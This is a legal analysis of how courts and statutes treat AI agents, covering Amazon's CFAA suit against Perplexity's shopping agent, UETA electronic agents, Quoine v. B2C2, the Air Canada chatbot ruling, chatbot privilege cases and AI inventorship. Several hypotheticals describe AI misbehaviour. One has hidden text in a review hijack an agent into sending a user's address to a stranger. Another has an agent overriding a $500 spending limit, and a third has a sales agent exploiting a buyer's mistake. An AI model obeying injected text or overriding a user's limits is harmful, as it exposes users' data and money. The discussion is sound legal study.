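Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. But Amazon had trouble enforcing the ban. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if this string had shown when it was active, but Perplexity chose not to send one that did. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

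### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, against Comet's agent, having indicated at a hearing that the decision was close. Her short written order focused on permission. As Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains, she found that the users had agreed to let the agent into their accounts but Amazon had not, and that Amazon's refusal was decisive.

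She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) identifies as the main precedent. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it caused messages to go out through Facebook to its users' friends, and it continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable even though the users had consented. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can ban him despite the friend's permission.

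If Perplexity is the one accessing Amazon's computers, Amazon has a strong case. But Judge Chesney did not explain why she treated Perplexity, rather than the customer, as the one gaining access. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), a guest post on a law professor's blog, argues that she ignored the novel part of the case, which is that the software acts on the account holder's instructions.

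The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and kept it on hold during the appeal.

### Why the user was the one who entered

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. On 4 August he joined a decision that rejected his analogy and cancelled the injunction, because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

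In the opinion's most widely quoted line, the court calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" as covering people and companies. It cited the definition in the federal firearms chapter, which Congress wrote for that chapter alone. That is an odd source, but the general definition in federal law also lists companies and individuals and does not mention software.

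Calling the Assistant a tool rules out the software as the one who enters, but not Perplexity, which is a corporation and so falls within "whoever". The court still had to decide whether Perplexity was using the tool to enter Amazon's computers. It relied on *Van Buren* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of one. The court reasoned that Perplexity's receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, "by themselves", amount to entry, and that the user had entered with the Assistant's help.

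Perplexity had compared Comet to Safari, Apple's browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. Nobody thinks Apple enters Amazon's computers when Safari does this. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, while the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon also noted that Perplexity itself had said the agent "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

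The court described this comparison without expressly adopting it, though it reached a very similar conclusion. The comparison fits the route the data takes, since in both cases only a browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. It fits less well on who makes the decisions, because Safari fills in an address the user saved earlier, whereas with Comet a model on Perplexity's servers may choose which of 40 blenders to open while the user is doing something else.

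Earlier cases gave the court little help. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge found no unauthorised access where a browser extension copied data that Facebook had already sent to its users, but the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the Assistant appears to do more than collect data passively. It distinguished *Power Ventures* mainly because the earlier judges had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook. That distinction is fair, but it leaves an awkward precedent in place, since a three-judge panel normally cannot overrule an earlier one. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling but noted that it did not revoke *Power Ventures*.

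The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were the intruder, shoppers who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping it, and the court doubted that Congress wanted that.

The opinion is weakest on California's statute, which also covers anyone who causes a computer "to be accessed". When Perplexity's servers send the browser a command to open a page and it does, Perplexity has arguably caused the access. The user also caused it by asking for a blender, but an event can have more than one cause. The court said only that the focus was still on the person accessing or causing the access, and that this person was the user.

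### Rehearing and the new complaint

The court said it had not created "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It decided only what "access" means under the two statutes, on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether Amazon's refusal would have made the access unauthorised, or whether the hours Amazon's staff spent detecting and blocking Comet count towards the $5,000 loss. The law firm ZwillGen lists tort claims and the vendor's control over its agent among the other open questions. Amazon can still set terms of service for its own customers.

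On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026), it argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on 10 September and left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

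The case then went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on an account of which computers communicate with which, and the court said it was not deciding what would follow from different facts.

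### An agent on the vendor's servers

Suppose the user makes the same request for a blender, but the browser runs on the vendor's server. The user can close the laptop while the vendor's computer logs in to Amazon, looks at blenders and places the order. Little has changed for the user, but the August ruling protects the vendor much less because the vendor's own computer now contacts Amazon. Judge Tung's picture of a user handing over the key also fits this case better.

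Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that don't work through the user's computer carry more legal risk, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid connecting directly from their own servers to other companies' sites. However, JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, notes that agents are moving onto providers' servers. The ruling may therefore cover a shrinking share of agents.

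A test based on connections has some merit, because the statute is about entering computers and engineers can usually establish which machine connected to which. A company whose own servers keep connecting after a warning also knows what it is doing. But the test has little to do with why the role matters. In both designs, the vendor's model makes the same choices and the vendor receives the same private account information. The court's worry about turning shoppers into accomplices applies just as much to people who use an agent in the cloud.

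Copyright law offers a precedent for ignoring where the machine is. Commenting on McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman cites *Cablevision*, a case about a company's video recording service for its subscribers. The court held that the subscribers made the recordings because they pressed the button. By that reasoning, a user could be the one who enters Amazon even when the access goes through a vendor's server. But a Cablevision subscriber chose the exact programme to record, whereas someone who asks an AI agent for a blender leaves most of the choices to the agent.

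Goldman also cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which supports the opposite conclusion. As he understands the facts, which are unclear, ticket brokers used RMG's software to buy scarce tickets, and RMG helped by routing their requests through IP addresses associated with RMG. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman expects that a software provider that does enough for its users will become the legally relevant actor, but it is not yet clear how much is enough. He predicts inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

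### An agent that ignores its instructions

The reasoning also weakens when the agent does something the user never wanted. Suppose a product review contains hidden text that the model mistakes for an instruction, so the Assistant opens the user's order history and sends their home address to a stranger. The user only asked for a blender, so it is hard to say that the user accessed the order history "with the help of" the Assistant.

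Perplexity argued on appeal that the Assistant has no "intent" apart from what the user directs it to do. That is a good argument while the agent follows its instructions, but once it departs from them, the vendor can no longer rely on the user's intent to explain what happened. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Under the August ruling, software cannot be the one who enters, whatever the answer.

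The CFAA may then apply only to the person who planted the text, if that person can be found, because neither the user nor the vendor intended the access. If the model made a mistake on its own, there is no attacker, and the CFAA may apply to nobody. This is probably the right result for a criminal statute, since prison is a poor response to a software error. Anyone who lost money would have to rely on another claim, such as negligence.

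An agent that disobeys its user could still help Amazon's case, because the court left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself gains entry. Instructions from the vendor's servers that the user would have refused are some evidence that the vendor was in control. Amazon would still have to prove intent, which might be possible if the vendor knew about a recurring fault and didn't fix it.

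### Whether websites should have to let agents in

Amazon says Comet creates security risks for its store and its customers. The Ninth Circuit found the evidence weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said it had addressed the risks and that the expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, but customers can judge that for themselves. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it also has a commercial reason to keep rivals out.

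The complaint about disguise is stronger. A shop that cannot tell an agent from a customer cannot slow the agent down, investigate it or warn the people using it. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the identifying string after Amazon first managed to block the Assistant. In *Power Ventures*, the court said that technical tricks do not excuse someone whose permission has ended, but the August ruling did not reach the question of permission. If only the user enters, disguising the agent does not make the vendor an intruder.

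JOLT Digest argues instead that who counts as accessing a website should depend on whether the agent is faithful to its user, not on how the servers are arranged, and that courts should presume authorisation. This approach would treat Comet and a cloud version of it alike. It also matches how people already shop. Someone who asks a relative to order a blender from their account would not expect to need Amazon's consent.

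Amazon cannot tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions, because it sees only clicks, and a hijacked agent may click much like an obedient one. If courts presumed authorisation, the website would have to prove otherwise using records that the vendor holds. The presumption would be easier to defend if it protected only agents that identify themselves and vendors that keep logs of their agents' actions.

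Vendors would object that websites will block any agent that identifies itself. The worry is realistic, since Amazon has also blocked Meta's AI, Muse, from its store. Judges could expect agents to identify themselves without making it a crime to use one on a website that refuses it. Amazon could then still block agents by technical means or close a customer's account, and customers who disliked that could shop elsewhere.

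### When only the user has entered

The Ninth Circuit wanted to protect users, but its reasoning would make them the main offenders if a later court decided that such access was unauthorised. The court treats the user as the only one who entered, whereas under Amazon's theory a Comet user might have been an accomplice to Perplexity's intrusion.

The danger to an ordinary shopper is small. Account holders have Amazon's permission to use their own accounts, and *Power Ventures* itself held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough to violate the CFAA. Amazon would probably have to withdraw a particular customer's permission before that customer could be liable under the Act. It also has little reason to sue people who buy things from it, and closing an account is much cheaper.

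The greater problem is that the user holds the role but has little control over the Assistant. The user can switch it on and watch what it does, but cannot inspect the model, see why it chose a page or fix a fault. Perplexity can do all three, but on the current evidence it does not hold the role. This leaves an oversight gap, because the CFAA gives the company little reason to make its agent behave well on other people's websites.

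Even working out what happened could be difficult. HaystackID, a company that handles digital evidence, notes that the records may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. In the blender example, Amazon would know which pages someone opened and the user might remember the request, but only Perplexity may be able to show what instructions its servers sent in between. A user trying to prove that the agent had not followed the request would need Perplexity's help, which the company might prefer not to give.

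Courts and legislatures could close part of this gap without changing who legally "accesses" a computer. The court left open negligence and other tort claims against Perplexity, and such claims could make a vendor liable for ignoring a known fault. Congress or a state could also require vendors to keep logs and hand them over after an incident, much as California can demand a robotaxi company's driving data without deciding who was driving.

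## Contracts: the "electronic agent" that binds its user but is not an agent

When Comet orders a blender, computer access law determines who entered Amazon's computers, and contract law determines who has to pay. American lawyers worked out most of the contract law answer in 1999. They created a new role for software, the "electronic agent", rather than asking whether software could fill a role meant for humans, as NHTSA later did with "driver".

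They needed one because a contract requires agreement, usually an offer from one side and an acceptance from the other. When a shop's website confirms an order at 3 a.m., nobody at the shop has agreed to the order or even knows about it. Either side could later regret the deal and argue that no contract existed.

### A role written for machines

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model state law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool that can start a transaction or respond to one, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual".

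The term "electronic agent" covers very simple software. In one of the drafters' examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts under preset conditions and the supplier's computer confirms the order. Under section 14, the two computers can form a contract even if no human knew what the computers were doing. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, as when someone buys a book from a website. The drafters explained that the intention a contract requires comes from the way people program and use the machine.

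Section 9 determines whose contract it is. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was "the act of the person", and the official comment counts an electronic agent's actions as those of the person using it. The software is therefore called an agent but has no duties, and the user must make any payment due under the contract.

Congress passed a parallel law in 2000, the E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code). Under the Act, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't specify when an action is attributable, so courts usually turn to UETA and the state's common law.

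UETA gives software this role only so that a contract cannot be challenged on the ground that a machine made it. The act does not change the rest of contract law or settle whether the software was allowed to access the shop's website.

### Why an electronic agent is not a legal agent

UETA's drafters described an electronic agent as a tool, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* takes the same view. According to its commentary, quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Kleinberger's textbook (2011) adds that this holds even when the program serves as an intermediary, as a shopping agent does. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, the Restatement treats the person using it like the user of any other faulty instrument.

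Agency law protects the principal in ways that the law of tools does not. A human agent owes the principal loyalty, so a broker who takes a secret commission from a seller normally has to hand it over to the client. An AI agent owes its user no such duty. If it steers her towards shops that pay its vendor, she would need a claim against the vendor, perhaps that the vendor was her legal agent or had misled her.

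Software also can't exceed its authority in the usual sense. A human agent's actual authority depends partly on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss wants a document in another city by 9 a.m. but gets on the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. Choosing a $150 courier over a $75 postal service is probably within the assistant's authority because the job is urgent. Software can disobey an instruction, but it is unclear whether it has beliefs that a court could call reasonable.

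Finally, a human agent who goes too far can be a defendant, and software can't.

Powell thinks the Restatement is out of date. Its commentary limits its treatment of programs as instruments to "at present", and he argues that its writers had simple automated programs in mind, not systems that respond to situations nobody planned for. He would recognise such systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. That would make it possible to say that an AI agent had exceeded its authority, but not to collect damages from it.

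UETA's drafters thought that software might learn to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" while the statute was in force, and they invited courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. AI agents therefore probably count as electronic agents. The legal result is much less clear when an AI agent acts against its user's instructions.

### A $500 limit and a $5,000 camera

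Suppose a woman tells her AI agent to buy a camera for at most $500, and it buys one for $5,000. The shop's software accepts the order at the shop's normal price, and she learns of the purchase when the camera arrives. Desai and Riedl cite a smaller, real mishap, in which a *Washington Post* columnist's AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

Her argument that she never agreed to this purchase probably fails under UETA, because a contract can form without human review and her electronic agent's act counts as hers. She could reply that the drafters had in mind a computer that follows its owner's conditions, whereas her agent broke the only condition she set. They reasoned that people are responsible for their tools because a tool has no will of its own, and they assumed that software could act only within its programming. It is unsettled whether the same rule covers an AI agent that overrides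 a clear instruction. I expect most courts would apply it anyway, because the shop could not see her instruction.

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent avoid the effect of the error if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. The parties cannot contract out of this rule. It would protect, for example, someone who typed 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page.

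The rule doesn't protect the woman with the camera, because the error in dealing with the shop was her software's rather than her own. The official comment leaves an electronic agent's errors mainly to the general law of mistake. The rule was meant to encourage shops to add confirmation pages, but these help little when an AI agent clicks through them.

The law of mistake makes it hard for a buyer to escape a contract when only she was mistaken. She usually has to show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal, that she did not bear the risk of it, and either that the seller had reason to know about it or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Plenty of people spend $5,000 on a camera, so the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake. A court might also decide that she took the risk by letting software buy without asking her first. She may not even have made a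 mistake in the legal sense, because she wrongly predicted that her software would obey her, and a wrong prediction normally doesn't count as one.

Her position is much stronger if the camera normally costs $500 and a glitch multiplied the price by ten, or if her agent told the shop about the limit. In both cases the shop had reason to know something was wrong.

If a human assistant had bought the camera, the assistant would have had no actual authority to spend $5,000. The purchase would bind the woman only if the assistant had apparent authority, meaning that the shop reasonably believed the assistant could spend that much because of something the woman had said or done. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* defines apparent authority as a power held by an "agent or other actor". As an instrument, software is neither, so a court would probably have to extend the doctrine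 to it by analogy. The shop would then point to the account she had opened and the payment card she had saved there, and she might well lose again.

Agency law might therefore make no difference to whether she has to pay the shop, but it would affect whom she could claim her loss from afterwards. If she resold the camera for $4,000, she would be $1,000 worse off, and she could claim that from a human assistant who had disobeyed her. With an AI agent, she could realistically claim only from the vendor, and whether she recovered anything would depend on the vendor's terms and on consumer and tort law.

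For reasons like these, Desai and Riedl don't want to apply agency law directly to AI agents. They treat it as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, partly by restricting the interfaces through which an agent reaches other services. A payment service that rejected any charge above $500 would have stopped this purchase, regardless of the model's output. They also want developers to train AI agents to put the user's interests first, as the duty of loyalty requires of human agents.

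### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

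Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

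The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a contract. The reasonable-care standard also works for software whose answers nobody wrote, since a company can test a chatbot and correct its errors without predicting every sentence. But a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and a finding of negligence doesn't determine whether two parties have a contract.

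### Whose knowledge counts

A much larger dispute in Singapore depended on what a programmer knew. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies by algorithm on an exchange that Quoine ran. In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's software off from outside market prices, and most orders disappeared from the exchange. Quoine's system began selling some customers' holdings automatically. For a nearly empty market, B2C2's software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades it sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092 bitcoin.

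Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew that the customers on the other side believed they were trading at close to market prices. But computers had placed the trades on both sides, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal asked whether the programmer of B2C2's software had written the fallback price knowing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and intending to take advantage of that. The majority found that he had not, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

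The majority's test suits B2C2's software because the software was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output. The programmer had chosen the fallback price, so it made sense to ask why they chose it. If B2C2 had used an AI agent based on a language model, there might have been no such choice. The engineers who trained the model would never have heard of the exchange, and the trader who gave it instructions might have written only "make money and limit the risk".

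The test could then reward sellers for not knowing what their software does. Suppose the shop in the camera example uses an AI sales agent, which detects from the conversation that the buyer's limit is $500 and that her software has misread the number, but closes the sale at $5,000. If a human salesperson had done this, agency law would normally treat the salesperson's knowledge as the shop's. But a tool has no knowledge to attribute to the shop, and no programmer knew about this buyer, so the shop might keep the sale under the majority's test.

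Lord Mance's approach handles this better. A court could ask what a reasonable person would have realised from the information the shop's system had, and the system's logs may well preserve that information. Sellers would object that this holds them responsible for thousands of conversations nobody has read. But the shop chose to have software rather than staff read them, and that choice shouldn't give it an advantage over buyers.

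### The UN's model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. The published text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) cover systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", so they apply to AI agents as well as to software like B2C2's.

Like UETA, the model law prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it (article 5). It is clearer than UETA about who the contract binds. UETA's comment refers to the person "operating or programing" the machine, but the user operates an AI agent and the vendor programs it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. If they haven't, each action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was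 unexpected. A court looks for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. In the camera example, that person is almost certainly the buyer, though the model law doesn't affect any claim she has against the vendor.

Article 10 prevents a party from using automation as an excuse for breaking the law or, according to the guide, a contract.

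Under article 8, which countries can leave out, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The woman would still probably lose against a shop that sold the camera at its normal price and had never heard of her limit. She would have a good argument against the shop whose sales agent had learned of the limit, because article 8 covers what the shop should have known and does not depend on a programmer.

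The first condition could become harder for users to meet if people learn that AI agents sometimes ignore spending limits, because a shop could then argue that the buyer should have expected it. Article 8 would therefore protect users less when AI agents are unreliable.

UNCITRAL also considered a general rule for determining a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. This rule would have been close to the majority's approach in *Quoine*. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges because countries' existing rules vary so much.

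The model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of adoptions, issued on 1 September, has no column for it, which suggests that no country has yet reported enacting it. Commonwealth countries may do so. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth's own model law on digital trade is meant to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

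### Why revising UETA is awkward

The 1999 wording is still in use in the United States. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, for example, had the original rule on automated transactions in March 2026. The U.S. Code lets states replace E-SIGN's main rules by adopting UETA as its drafters approved it in 1999. A state that rewrote UETA to add something like article 8 might lose that exemption. It would then have to show that its changes are consistent with E-SIGN and do not favour a particular technology for creating or authenticating electronic records, and its statute would have to refer to E-SIGN expressly.

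A separate statute on mistakes by AI agents would probably avoid most of this, because E-SIGN overrides state requirements for paper and handwritten signatures but doesn't change other state rules about the parties' rights and obligations.

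## Roles kept for humans: lawyer, inventor, author and prescriber

On 10 February 2026 two federal judges ruled on whether the opposing side can read what someone typed into a chatbot while preparing for a court case. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI system (*United States v. Heppner*). In Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) refused to make a woman hand over the work she had done with ChatGPT for a lawsuit against her former employer (*Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*).

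Neither judge thought a chatbot could be a lawyer. They reached different results partly because the law protects legal preparation in two ways, only one of which always requires a lawyer.

### Privilege, work product and the accountant

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting or giving legal advice. It lets clients tell their lawyers the truth, including facts that hurt their case. Courts interpret the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them. A client who shares the communication with an outsider usually loses the privilege.

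Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. In federal civil cases, it covers documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative". An opponent can overcome the protection by showing a substantial need for the material, though a lawyer's own opinions are much better protected. Sharing the material normally ends the protection only if the recipient is the opponent or is likely to pass it on.

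In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), an appeals court held that attorney-client privilege can cover a client's conversations with a nonlawyer whose help is "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the client's consultation with the lawyer. The case concerned an accountant at a tax law firm, whom the court compared to an interpreter. Under this rule, the accountant can take part in the confidential conversation without becoming a lawyer.

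### Heppner's reports and Warner's drafts

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defences. He later shared them with his lawyers, who had not asked for them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Judge Rakoff held that this was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. He added that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", in this case with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. In his view, the benefits of a lawyer's role depend on the licence and those duties. Arizona and Texas took nearly the opposite approach to driving when they gave software or its owner the driver's role without requiring a driving test.

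Rakoff also found that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He found that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any, but thought this was a closer question. If counsel had told Heppner to use Claude, he wrote, Claude might arguably have "functioned in a manner akin to a highly trained professional" acting as the lawyer's agent under *Kovel*.

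That remark decided nothing, but it is hard to reconcile with the *Restatement*'s view that a computer program cannot be an agent. It also refers to Claude rather than Anthropic, although only Anthropic could agree to act for a lawyer. These problems may not matter much in practice, because the role would only keep the conversation secret. Claude would owe the client nothing, and the lawyer would still be responsible for the advice.

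Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment discrimination case when the defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools. Judge Patti denied the request because it came 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence. Patti also reasoned, in the alternative, that the work-product rule protected her material and that she had not given up that protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs "are tools, not persons". The Ninth Circuit later used almost the same phrase about Perplexity's shopping assistant. Patti applied the work-product rule to the employer too, and refused to let Warner see the company's internal investigation reports.

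### What the facts explain and what they don't

*Heppner and Gilbarco*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, argues that the rulings are consistent because each judge applied old rules to different facts. That is right about privilege. Patti did not hold that a conversation with ChatGPT is privileged, and nothing in his order contradicts Rakoff's view that Claude is not a lawyer.

JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* puts too much weight on whether AI is a third party or a tool. It argues that Rakoff, who treated AI as a third party, and Patti, who treated it as a tool, directly conflict and that only one of them can be right. But Warner would have kept her work-product protection even if ChatGPT were a person, because it was not her opponent. And even if Claude is a tool, Anthropic receives what users type into it. Whether that destroys confidentiality should depend on what the company may do with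 the text. Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues (2026), in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, point out that Claude lets users opt out of training and that the court did not address whether Heppner had done so. Neither ruling covers a business version of a chatbot with negotiated confidentiality terms.

The judges disagree about whether a person's own preparation counts as work product. Rakoff limited the protection to material prepared by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request. He refused to follow *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil case in which another New York judge had protected a litigant's own material. Under Rakoff's view, Warner's material would have been protected only if she were treated as her own lawyer.

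Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that Rakoff was wrong about this because the federal civil and criminal rules both mention documents that a party makes. Rakoff's answer on the criminal rule was that it limits what a defendant must hand over before trial, whereas the FBI had seized Heppner's documents under a warrant. Roth and Wexler accept that a claim of privilege cannot block a valid warrant, but it can limit what investigators read afterwards. Rakoff's view has some support from a federal appeals court in the South, which held in 1981 that material a client prepares is never work product.

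They also reject the idea that *Kovel* applies only if a lawyer directs the use of AI. The *Kovel* court saw no significant difference between a lawyer who sends a client to an interpreter and a client who brings one along. On that reasoning, whether *Kovel* applies depends on whether the client needed the chatbot in order to consult the lawyer.

This reading of *Kovel* is convincing, but it would not protect every conversation. One appeals court requires the helper to be "nearly indispensable", and Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might have lost anyway. Their argument is strongest for someone whose public defender has hundreds of clients and no time to research the case.

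### Later rulings on AI and litigation

Most later decisions have favoured the person using AI. In March a Colorado judge protected another self-represented worker in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and because someone without a lawyer is "simultaneously the party and the advocate".

That second distinction does not explain *Tate*, a Texas business dispute in which the party using ChatGPT had a lawyer. The judge reviewed the conversations privately and ruled in June that a non-lawyer's chats can be work product, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He expressly rejected the defendants' reliance on *Heppner*, as the National Law Review reports. The Texas rule's protection of material prepared "by or for a party" explains the result better than whether the party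 had a lawyer.

The next day a New York state judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented man's entire ChatGPT account. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, describe this as the first such ruling on a demand aimed at the AI company. Criminal defendants have done less well. Roth and Wexler note that in *United States v. Kim*, also in June, a federal judge in New York rejected a privilege challenge to a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts. All of these are trial court decisions, so other judges are free to disagree.

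The protection covers a person's own thinking, but it does not excuse careless handling of the other side's secrets. The Colorado judge ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had used with confidential information and barred him from putting more of it into ordinary chatbots. The Texas judge ordered the release of pages that weren't work product.

On 2 December a Kansas judge held that giving an AI agent access to confidential files amounted to submitting them, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026). The ruling came in a trademark case between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who was representing himself. Tillman had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying in writing the safeguards that a court order required. He had argued that he uploaded nothing because the files stayed on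 his own drive.

In each of these cases the duties stay with a human. Anyone who signs a federal court filing, whether or not they have a lawyer, must make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. But a person who relies on a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer may be unable to tell a sound legal argument from one that only seems plausible, which would leave the chatbot's work without effective oversight.

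### The inventor must be an "individual"

Rakoff had to reason from the purpose of a privilege, but patent judges had a statutory definition to work from. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor of both. The Patent Act defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter.

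The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held that this means a human being. The Supreme Court had already read the word that way in another statute, and the Patent Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself". The definition excludes companies as well as software, so a company can own a patent only if it gets the rights from a human inventor.

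*Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) was harder, because the Copyright Act does not define "author". Thaler had tried to register a picture, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. A federal appeals court in Washington looked at how the Act uses the word. The author is the first owner of the copyright, and a machine can't own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can inherit certain rights. The court concluded that a human must have created the work in the first instance.

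Thaler's best counter-argument was that companies are often authors. Under the Act, the employer "is considered the author" of a manual that an employee writes at work. This is a deeming clause like those in the driving statutes, and the court used it against him. Congress had to deem the employer to be the author because the employer did not write the manual, and no clause deems a machine to be an author. The Supreme Court declined to hear either of Thaler's cases.

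### When nobody can claim the work

Both courts did not decide how much a human must contribute when AI does part of the work. In its 2024 guidance, the US Patent and Trademark Office borrowed a test for joint inventors, which required a human to have contributed significantly. In November 2025, the office replaced this with guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception. Under that test, at least one human must have formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

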